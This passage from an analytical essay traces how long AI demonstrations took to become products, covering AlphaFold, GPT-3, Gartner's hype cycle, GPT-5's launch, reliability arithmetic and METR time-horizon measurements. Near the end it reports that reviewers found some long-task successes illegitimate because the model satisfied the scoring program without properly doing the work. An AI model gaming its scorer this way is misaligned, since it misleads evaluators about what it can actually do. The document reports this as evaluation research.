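Some demonstrations led to products quickly. On 30 November 2020, the organizers of a contest called CASP announced that DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The shape determines much of what a protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years.

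Every two years, CASP's organizers ask competitors to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have measured these shapes but not yet published them, so nobody can pick easy cases or look up the answers. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later the database held more than 200 million. By October 2024, when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, more than two million people had used it.

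AlphaFold also made many wrong or useless predictions. In human proteins, DeepMind was confident about the position of only 58 per cent of the amino acids, the units that make up a protein. But the program gave each position a confidence score, so biologists could see which parts to ignore. Researchers could also test a prediction in the laboratory, where a bad one wasted their time but endangered no patients. Predicting a protein's shape is only an early step in making a medicine, which still needs years of trials. Anyone who expected quick cures because of the announcement made the same kind of inference as Watson's buyers.

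GPT-3 had no such test. OpenAI gave selected users access to the language model in June 2020, and within weeks they were posting poems, working web pages and passable imitations of famous authors that it had written. Many observers thought the examples were carefully selected. Altman himself tweeted that July that the hype was "way too much". Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's common-sense failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, a person drinks a glass of cranberry juice mixed with a spoonful of grape juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the person died.

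The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had spent weeks experimenting with GPT-3, replied to this kind of criticism that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He meant that a failure might show only that the user had phrased the request badly. Branwen was partly right. In 2022 researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google showed that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a later version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model was the same in both tests, so the lower score reflected the wording of the prompt as much as the model's ability.

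People can use that argument to excuse any failure, and a product also has to work for users who don't know the right words. But the enthusiasts' view of what GPT-3 could become proved more accurate than the sceptics'. GitHub Copilot, built on a descendant of GPT-3, went on general sale in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed five months later. The sceptics had described the faults correctly, but larger models and better training soon reduced most of them.

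### How long each product took

The table gives the first year people could rely on a product for a narrow use, and the year they could rely on one for roughly what the demonstration had suggested.

| Demonstration | Narrow use | Delay (years) | Suggested use | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | Weather bulletins, late 1970s | About 23 | Translating most everyday text, 2006–2016 | 52–62 |
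| Perceptron, 1958 | Reading cheques, mid-1990s | About 38 | Recognizing objects in photos, about 2015 | About 57 |
| ELIZA, 1966 | None | – | Conversation on any subject, 2022 | 56 |
| SHRDLU, 1970 | Simple phone commands, 2011 | 41 | Following complex instructions on a computer, 2022 | 52 |
| DARPA race, 2005 | Taxi rides in part of Phoenix, 2020 | 15 | Driving anywhere, not yet | Over 21 |
| Watson, 2011 | Searching medical research, about 2025 | 14 | Choosing cancer treatments, no clear date | – |
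| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Predicted protein shapes, 2021 | Under 1 | Shapes for nearly all known proteins, 2022 | Under 2 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Suggesting code, 2022 | 2 | General writing assistant, 2022 | 2.5 |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. ChatGPT still made things up in 2022, so a stricter reader might choose a later year, and a linguist might say machines still cannot translate poetry. Moving any date by five years would not close the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

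The four oldest delays all ended between about 2015 and 2022 because of the same breakthrough, large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data with fast chips. If that breakthrough had come 20 years earlier, all four delays would have been shorter, so they are not independent of one another.

The table also combines two kinds of delay. Nobody developed the Georgetown codes, ELIZA's keywords or SHRDLU's procedures into the products that eventually did the job, and the medical chatbots of the 2020s do not descend from Watson. In these cases, the delay is how long it took people to invent a different method. Rosenblatt's networks, the DARPA cars, AlphaFold and GPT-3 each led to products through steady work on the same basic method, and their delays to a narrow use were about 38, 15, under 1 and 2 years, respectively. So it is useful to ask whether the method behind a new demonstration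 can be improved or will have to be replaced.

### What the cases have in common

Narrow inputs explain much of the delay between these demonstrations and products. Garvin chose the sentences to be translated, Winograd limited his program to a simulated table of blocks, and DARPA kept ordinary traffic off its desert course. But AlphaFold was also narrow, handling only proteins, and it succeeded quickly because its users wanted exactly what CASP had tested. The difference between the inputs in a demonstration and the inputs in use matters more than how narrow the demonstration was. Watson shows this most clearly, because its quiz clues covered almost every subject but were nothing like a cancer patient's notes.

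The danger of errors slowed self-driving cars and the medical version of Watson, but had much less to do with the older cases. A clumsy translation of a Soviet chemistry paper would not have killed anyone. ALPAC objected that somebody had to correct each page, which made machine translation more expensive than hiring a translator. The effort of checking therefore matters along with the harm from a mistake. AlphaFold's confidence scores made its predictions easier to check, and programmers could check suggested code by running it.

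Slow institutions are the weakest of the usual explanations for the delays. The CIA paid for Georgetown's research within months, MD Anderson spent $62 million on Watson, and the Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron from the start. These buyers were, if anything, too eager, and lost interest after the systems disappointed them. Regulation has affected where driverless cars may operate, but Waymo carried passengers without a driver for years before California's November ban, which the state imposed because of how the cars had behaved.

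### What a list of famous cases can show

These eight demonstrations are famous, and people tend to remember a demonstration because something dramatic followed. A front-page promise followed by a humiliating government report makes a better story than a program that did roughly what its makers expected. Machines that read addresses to sort post, and software that spotted stolen credit cards, became useful without public spectacle, so they rarely appear in lists like this one.

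Remembering failures more often than successes can greatly distort the record. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60 of 100 demonstrations lead to a dependable product within five years. If historians remember half of the 40 disappointments but only one in twenty of the successes, their list will contain 20 disappointments and 3 successes. Readers would conclude that 87 per cent of demonstrations disappoint, when the true figure is 40 per cent. A list of famous failures is therefore compatible with a world in which most demonstrations succeed. The bias can also run the other way, because people forget the many demonstrations that drew no attention and never led to a product.

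A demonstration from 2020 cannot yet have a known delay of more than six years, so the table could show delays shrinking from half a century to a year or two even if progress had not sped up. A fairer comparison is how many demonstrations had a dependable narrow use within six years. None of the four from before 1971 did, and neither did the DARPA race or Watson, but AlphaFold and GPT-3 did. Those two successes are consistent with faster progress but would not establish it alone, though other evidence supports it much more strongly. The result also depends on the choice of examples, since the list could have included a 2020 robot that still cannot fold laundry instead of AlphaFold.

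Even so, a biased list can disprove claims that something always or never happens. AlphaFold shows that an impressive AI result is not always years away from use, and Georgetown–IBM shows that a working demonstration does not always mean a product is close. These two examples cannot show how common either outcome is. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow every AI demonstration from one year's conferences or newspapers, including those since forgotten.

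## Whether interest in generative AI followed the hype cycle

Several famous AI demonstrations of earlier decades led to excitement, then a loss of faith, and only much later a useful product. The consulting firm Gartner publishes a chart of this pattern, called the hype cycle, which managers and journalists have used to judge generative AI since ChatGPT's release. Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of the curve in 2023 and in the trough by 2025. Over the same years, more people used it and investors put more money into it, but many companies struggled to show a return, so whether interest rose and collapsed depends on how "interest" is defined.

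### How Gartner makes the chart

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, soon after joining Gartner as an analyst. It plots expectations of a technology over time, and Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

- Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof.
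- Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
- Slope of Enlightenment: companies work out where the technology helps, and better versions appear.
- Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Fenn, who borrowed the style of the names from John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress*, combined two simpler curves. One is a bell curve of excitement, which rises and falls quickly. The other is an S-curve of performance, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. As an equation, the idea is roughly:

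Expectations = excitement + performance

Expectations therefore fall only while excitement fades faster than performance improves. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for two technologies that get the same burst of excitement, one improving slowly and the other quickly.

| Year | Excitement | Slow technology: performance | Slow technology: expectations | Fast technology: performance | Fast technology: expectations |
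|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 110 | 125 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 130 | 130 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 140 | 140 |

Expectations of the slow technology drop from 100 to 20 before recovering. Expectations of the fast one have no trough, although the excitement was just as brief. But Gartner draws every technology on the same curve, which includes a trough, and the curve's vertical axis has no units.

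Analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the hype cycle. Each technology on a chart usually has its own analyst, who draws on talks with clients and vendors, adoption forecasts, news coverage and sometimes Google Trends, then defends the position to colleagues. One analyst estimated that 50 or 60 people argue over a typical chart. Another admitted that less experienced colleagues tend to move technologies forward every year without real evidence, and said that nobody ever moves one back, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

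Gartner has broken that last rule. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that Gartner moved cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, from the slope back to the trough in 2024. Gartner explained that many new generative AI services had arrived, and that customers had had trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. The correction was reasonable, but it shows that a dot on the chart can keep its name while the technology it represents changes.

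Gartner sells advice based on the chart. It produces more than 130 hype cycles a year covering over 1,900 innovations, according to its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*, and clients pay for the full reports and for access to analysts. It earned about $6.5 billion in 2025 from research, conferences and consulting. Gartner has a reason to be accurate, because clients who lose money on bad advice may cancel. But it also benefits from presenting every technology as having a risky time and a good time to buy, because clients then need advice on when to buy.

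### How well the curve forecasts

Supporters can point to the dot-com crash, which a Gartner colleague of Fenn's used the curve to forecast in 1999. Fenn thinks this validated the idea. But it is a single success, and other people were also warning that internet shares were overpriced.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, systematically searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found mismatches with Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

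In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, published in August 2024, The Economist extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, tracing technologies through Gartner's past charts and adding its own data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover.

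If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, and those that rise again go on to widespread use, they imply the rest of the picture. Four in ten of the technologies in the trough must add up to a fifth of the total, so about half must enter the trough at some point. Out of 100 technologies:

- about 50 never enter the trough, because they either succeed without a slump or fade away
- about 30 enter it and do not recover
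- about 20 complete the whole path.

On these figures, a technology in the trough has a 40 per cent chance of recovery, whereas Gartner's curve shows it recovering in time. But The Economist's estimate also has a weakness, because Gartner removes technologies from some charts after at most three years to make room for new ones. A technology that disappears from the charts may have failed or become too ordinary to list. Mullany also found that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies since 2000 in their early stages, and its analysts now cite the smartphone as a reminder to new recruits.

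Simulations offer some support for the shape of the hype cycle. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, linked expectations, media attention, adoption and technical progress so that each could influence the others, and expectations overshot much as they do on Gartner's curve. The work is preliminary, and the paper describes the real-world evidence for hype cycles as mixed. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) showed that social dynamics alone can produce the whole curve, including the recovery. If they are right, renewed enthusiasm is weak evidence that a technology has matured, because it can return without any improvement in the product.

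### Expectations as a cause

In Fenn's account, excitement fades while performance improves on its own schedule. Since the 1990s, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente and others have argued instead that expectations help determine what engineers build, because promises attract money and talent. Once funders and researchers accept a promise, it becomes a target, and those who miss it have to explain why.

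Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because companies believed it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers came to treat this as a timetable, and the doubling continued for decades partly because each company invested heavily to keep up, expecting its rivals to do the same.

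This account allows for different patterns of hype in different technologies. In 2013 van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the pattern varied greatly. They also found that a field's ability to survive disappointment depended on how hopes for particular projects fitted with broader hopes for the field and for society. A failed project does less damage if people still want what the wider field promises.

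Gartner's chart can influence the events it predicts. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh Business School argue that Gartner's products affect when firms invest, how governments set funding priorities and which start-ups seem credible. One former analyst recalled large American banks that divided their innovation budgets according to the charts. Another had a client who complained of buying a technology too early because Gartner had said it would mature faster than it did. If buyers hold back because Gartner places a technology in the trough, its sales will fall and the placement will look correct.

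Generative AI fits the sociologists' account quite well. ChatGPT's popularity frightened Google into moving staff to AI products, and in September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Three years later, Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can say how good Claude would have been without the money, but training large models is expensive, and investment driven by the excitement of 2023 surely paid for some of the progress that followed. In the equation above, excitement would then raise performance, and a large enough burst of excitement could prevent the trough that would otherwise follow it.

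Money does not guarantee this result. IBM spent billions on health data for Watson without producing the cancer adviser it had advertised. The theory also explains the past better than it predicts the future, since it can account for both a promise that came true and one that collapsed.

Public testing may have corrected expectations too. Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after ChatGPT's launch, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don’t believe the GenAI hype* (2026). Brattstrom said that companies usually project a vision that everyone else absorbs, but because anyone could try ChatGPT, people used social media to teach one another what it could and couldn't do. The wildest predictions disappeared, but interest remained.

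A composition effect could explain part of this. But if X users had calmed down by the spring of 2023, they did so months before Gartner announced the peak. Gartner's clients are companies, which were still deciding what to buy.

### Where Gartner put generative AI

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). In August 2023, Gartner (2023) put it at the peak and expected it to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years, or between August 2025 and August 2028. That period has not ended, and it is too wide to be much help to a company deciding when to buy.

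| Date | Gartner's placement |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Generative AI appears for the first time |
| August 2023 | At the peak |
| June 2024 | Just past the peak |
| November 2025 | AI falling further into the trough |
| July 2026 | Assistants such as ChatGPT nearing the plateau |
| 2026 | AI agents at the peak |

Gartner's explanations mostly concerned value. In June 2024 it said that AI investment had reached a new high but that generative AI had in most cases not delivered the expected business value, as 404 Media reported. In 2025 it found that organizations had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI the year before, yet fewer than 30 per cent of AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the return (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough*, 2025). That July, Gartner (2025) placed generative AI for procurement, the buying of a company's supplies,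 in the trough. It blamed uneven returns and said that scattered, low-quality data made the results less accurate. By November, Gartner's *3Q25 High Tech Roundup* (2025) described AI as going "deeper into the Trough of Disillusionment".

Eight months later, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) gave a more positive assessment. It described language models as the most mature technology on the chart and forecast that chat assistants would soon reach the plateau, but also that at least half of generative AI projects would overrun their budgets through 2028.

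Meanwhile AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, often by operating other software, had taken over the peak. Gartner (2025) put them there in August 2025, and Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still had them there a year later. Most agents run on the same kind of language model as the chat assistants, so Gartner had the same technology in the trough as generative AI and at the peak as agents. Part of the supposed loss of interest was therefore customers moving on to the next use of the same models.

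Gartner (2026) said on 1 October 2026 that companies were now less concerned with what AI models could do and whether they could build with them. They were more concerned with whether their applications were reliable and paid for themselves, and whether they could account for what the AI did and what it cost. Gartner recommended software that monitors for "plausible but incorrect outputs", but described the market for it as immature.

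Only 17 per cent of organizations in Gartner's survey of technology executives had deployed AI agents, while more than 60 per cent expected to do so within two years. Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks.

The use of agents could still grow rapidly if the forecast is right. Suppose that 60 of every 100 organizations try agents, including the 17 that already have them. The other 43 would start a first project. If they cancelled 40 per cent of those projects, about 26 would succeed, and the number of organizations with agents would rise from 17 to 43. This is a rough calculation, because some of the original 17 may also give up and some organizations will try again after a failure. The 40 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel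 other software projects. Gartner first published the figure in June 2025 and did not change it in 2026, although the models had improved a great deal by then.

### Attention, investment, use and value

Gartner's single axis combines four quantities. Attention is how much people talk about a technology, investment is the money that goes into building it, use is how many people rely on it and how often, and value is what they gain from it. Any one of these can fall without the others falling.

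Juan Pablo Mora-López, David Lopez-Lopez and Olga Rivera-Hernaez tested Gartner's placement in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (2026), using public data on venture capital, the number of new companies, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage. They reasoned that these should fall if people were losing faith in generative AI. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from Lopez-Lopez's business school, Esade, reports that news coverage fluctuated but the indicators as a whole kept growing. The researchers suggest that a technology may skip parts of the curve when its makers offer it free to individuals, as OpenAI did. They describe their work as exploratory.

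The one clear dip came in 2023. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT website traffic declines for third month* (2023) reports Similarweb's estimates that visits to ChatGPT fell by about 10 per cent in June, 10 per cent in July and 3.2 per cent in August. That left 1.43 billion visits in August, about 22 per cent fewer than in May. The average visitor's time on the site also fell, from 8.7 minutes in March to 7 minutes in August. The number of different visitors rose slightly in August, so the fall in visits that month came from people visiting less often.

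Mora-López et al. suspect that school and university holidays caused the dip. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that such a dip might still be a bad sign. Internet and early iPhone adoption did not pause for the summer, he argued, because in a real boom new users hide any seasonal dip. He saw a visible dip as a sign of a mature product. He was probably right that growth had slowed, since holidays alone would not have caused such a clear dip in December 2022. But ChatGPT was far from mature, since its audience kept growing for years.

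Investment figures from the same summer were mixed. CFO Dive reported estimates from the research firm PitchBook that the number of venture capital deals in generative AI fell from 146 to 107 in the third quarter of 2023, while their total value rose by about 39 per cent to $6.1 billion. Without Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, the total would have been about $2.1 billion, less than half of the previous quarter's. According to Esade, PitchBook found that AI was still among the largest recipients of venture capital through 2025 and into 2026.

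Attention did not fall either, at least among programmers. Zach Perkel of the AI company Fractal counted the AI stories among 24,910 posts that reached the top ten on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* reports that the presence of AI stories grew about tenfold between early 2019 and August 2025. Gartner was moving generative AI towards the trough that summer. Perkel's count includes hostile stories, so it measures how much people discussed AI, not how much they liked it.

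| Quantity | Evidence | Was there a slump? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hacker News stories, 2019 to August 2025 | No, about a tenfold rise |
| Investment | Venture capital, 2023 to 2026 | Fewer deals in late 2023, then strong growth |
| Use | ChatGPT visits and weekly users | Three months in 2023, then strong growth |
| Value | Company leaders' satisfaction with returns, 2025 | Low, but with no earlier high point to fall from |

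Gartner talked about a trough mainly because of value, which none of the five public indicators measures. Mora-López and his co-authors have therefore shown that investors and users did not lose interest, but not that companies were getting their money's worth. Investors can also keep funding something that disappoints its customers, as they did in the late 1990s.

Value is the hardest of the four to measure. *The GenAI Divide*, an August 2025 report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became famous for its claim that 95 per cent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. For specialized business tools, the report found that about 60 per cent of organizations had looked into one, 20 per cent had run a trial and 5 per cent had put one into use with a measurable benefit. Most of the other 95 per cent had therefore never run a trial, and about a quarter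 of the organizations that ran one succeeded. The report also found that staff at more than 90 per cent of the companies used personal AI tools for work, often when the company had bought none. Any gains from this use would not appear in a company's accounts of its AI projects.

The Financial Times column *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’* looked for value in the big US technology companies, which know the models best. The research company Alpine Macro had described them as enjoying a "jobless profit boom" with accelerating productivity. But these firms also sell AI services and computing power, so some of their profit comes from other companies' spending on AI, including spending that has not yet paid off.

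### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after Gartner announced its new AI chart and nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Sam Altman had raised expectations very high. He compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert" in any subject. The evening before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*.

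The launch of GPT-5 went badly. One chart in OpenAI's presentation showed a taller bar for 52.8 per cent than for 69.1 per cent. GPT-5 used software called a router to send each question to either a quick model or a slower one that reasoned at length. The router broke on the first day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users who missed the friendlier style of one of them, GPT-4o, protested so loudly that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Altman later told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

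Many users also found GPT-5 only a little better than what they already had. How large the improvement looked depended on which earlier model it was compared with. METR, which timed programmers with and without AI, also estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5 was about two hours and 17 minutes. The table compares GPT-5 with GPT-4 and with o3, OpenAI's strongest earlier reasoning model. The doubling time is the number of months between releases divided by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which task length grew.

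| Earlier model | Release | Task length | GPT-5's improvement | Months between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes | About 27 times | 29 | About 6 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1.5 hours | About 1.5 times | Under 4 | About 6 months |

By this measure, progress had continued at the same pace, slightly faster than METR's long-run average of about seven months per doubling. GPT-5 felt like a small step because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, which had already given paying users most of the gain. People on the free service saw a bigger change. Altman said the share of them using reasoning models each day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent within days of the launch.

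METR's estimate covers only software tasks and accepts a 50 per cent failure rate, so it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 was pleasant or dependable. But people were disappointed largely because of what OpenAI had promised. If OpenAI had called the model o4 and released it without the Death Star image, the same improvement would probably have seemed routine.

Commentators drew two conclusions from the launch of GPT-5, which should be judged separately. Some said that the model was not what Altman had advertised, and they were right. A model that could replace a doctoral expert on any subject would not have needed users to check its facts, and later events don't change what OpenAI delivered that August. Others took the launch as a sign that AI progress was running out. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and *The New Yorker* published the computer scientist Cal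 Newport's essay "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Altman added to the pessimism by saying that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

The forecast of a plateau was wrong, and AI got much better within little more than a year. The people who made the forecast had judged the speed of a whole field by the gap between a product and its advertising. Even at the time, people kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI counted about 700 million weekly users when it released GPT-5, and the number kept rising that autumn.

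## How reliability sets the time from demonstration to product

In August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take people a little over two hours about half the time. That was remarkable at the time, but a company that gave it such tasks would have had to find the failures and redo the work. Much of the delay between a demonstration and a product is the time it takes to make failures rarer, less harmful or easier to catch. This can take months for one use and decades for another.

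### How much a success proves

One success is much weaker evidence of reliability than a long run of successes. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give the observed run a probability below 5 per cent, so the lowest success rate they cannot rule out after n straight successes is 0.05^(1/n).

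| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lowest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

These figures hold only if no failures were left out and the test cases resemble real use. Ruling out rare disasters takes far more evidence. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do.

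### When a task has many steps

Most useful work consists of many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To complete the whole task 90 per cent of the time, the system must succeed at each step with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5 per cent.

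| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A system that would almost always fail at a long job can therefore do well in a short demonstration. But real errors are rarely independent, so the table can understate how often long tasks succeed. Suppose half of all 20-step tasks contain only steps the system always gets right, while in the other half each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The average step still succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but 56 per cent of the tasks now succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

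METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this kind of clustering in GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every run, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks. So it would have been dependable only for someone who knew which third it could do.

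Clustering also makes retrying less useful, because a system that always fails a task will fail it again. Retrying helps when failures are partly random and something detects them. Suppose an agent's steps succeed 95 per cent of the time, a test detects 80 per cent of the failures, and the agent retries those steps once. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8 per cent, and the same model completes the 20-step task 79 per cent of the time instead of 36 per cent.

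An unnoticed error can spoil all the work that follows it. An agent that misreads the request at the third of 20 steps may carry out the remaining 17 perfectly and still produce something useless. Better error detection can therefore shorten the wait for a product as much as a better model can.

### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy gave a rule of thumb for how long the improvement takes. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and then worked on self-driving at Tesla for five years. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has its "first nine". Reaching 99 per cent adds a second nine, and 99.9 per cent a third. In his experience, each step in this "march of nines" takes about the same amount of work.

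The rule explains why a system can look almost finished for years. Someone who uses a product ten times a day sees, on average, one failure a day at 90 per cent reliability, one every ten days at 99 per cent, and one every hundred days at 99.9 per cent. Each added nine makes failures ten times rarer, which matters a great deal to a person who depends on the product. But the success rate rises by nine percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and a viewer watching a few attempts would not notice the last two improvements.

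Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla had gone through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, getting from 90 to 99.999 per cent reliability would take about seven to ten years. Failures would halve every six to nine months, which is steady exponential progress but still feels slow. In about 2014, Karpathy took a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the product was very close, but Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public until 2020.

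The march of nines is Karpathy's impression as an engineer, not a measured law, and he was unsure how many nines his own team had gained. The number of nines also depends on the unit, so companies can choose the unit that makes their product sound more reliable. A car that needs help once in 1,000 miles is 99.9 per cent reliable per mile but only about 99 per cent reliable per ten-mile trip.

### Why ChatGPT could be a product at once

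Not every use needs many nines. Let B be the benefit of a correct result, L the loss from a wrong one, and C the cost of running the system and checking its work. On average, the system is worth using when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L + C. The success rate at which it breaks even is:

p = (L + C) / (B + L)

The table applies the formula to four uses, with made-up amounts in dollars.

| Use | Benefit if right | Loss if wrong | Cost of checking | Break-even success rate |
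|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email, which the user reads before sending | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Answering a factual question, which the user looks up | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 45% |
| Answering a factual question, which the user trusts | 5 | 100 | 0 | 95% |
| Driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.999% |

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it was probably well above the break-even point for emails, poems and simple code, and below it for facts that nobody checked, so it was ready as a product for some uses and not for others. A driverless taxi has only one main use, which falls in the bottom row.

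Errors in a draft are also easier to catch than errors in driving. A person reading a bad draft can take as long as necessary and catch the error before it does any harm. A passenger in a driverless car may have a second or less, and probably isn't watching the road. Checking a draft takes a few seconds, while checking the car requires a trained person in the driver's seat, whose wages cancel the savings from removing the driver. Waymo has dealt with this partly through remote staff, and Karpathy told Patel that in some sense the industry had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them".

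A wide range of inputs delays a product when the system has to handle all of them, but matters much less when users can choose what to use it for. ChatGPT received far more varied inputs than a self-driving car does, yet this hardly delayed it, because users could stop using it for requests it handled badly. A self-driving car cannot skip a closed construction zone halfway through a journey.

Karpathy pointed out that professional programming is more like driving than chatting. A mistake in a weekend project does little harm, but a mistake in a large company's software could expose the personal data of millions of people. A model can therefore be ready for hobbyists years before it is ready for a bank.

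### What the latest measurements show

METR estimates a model's "time horizons" by fitting a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer. The estimate for GPT-5 was a 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent; the 80 per cent horizon is where it crosses 80 per cent. The AI usually works on a task for much less time than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is more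 than 15 times GPT-5's horizon of August 2025.

The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the ratio was about four. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the long run. If the ratio stays between four and eleven, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of roughly four to ten hours. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

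The longest estimates are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Few skilled people have time to take such tests, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the set it introduced in January. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate because the model had satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the work.

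Passing automatic tests is also easier than producing work a colleague would accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of the passing work ready to use without changes. Typical problems were missing documentation and poor test coverage, and fixing them would have taken about 26 minutes on average. The model is old now, but people still find a similar gap with much stronger ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

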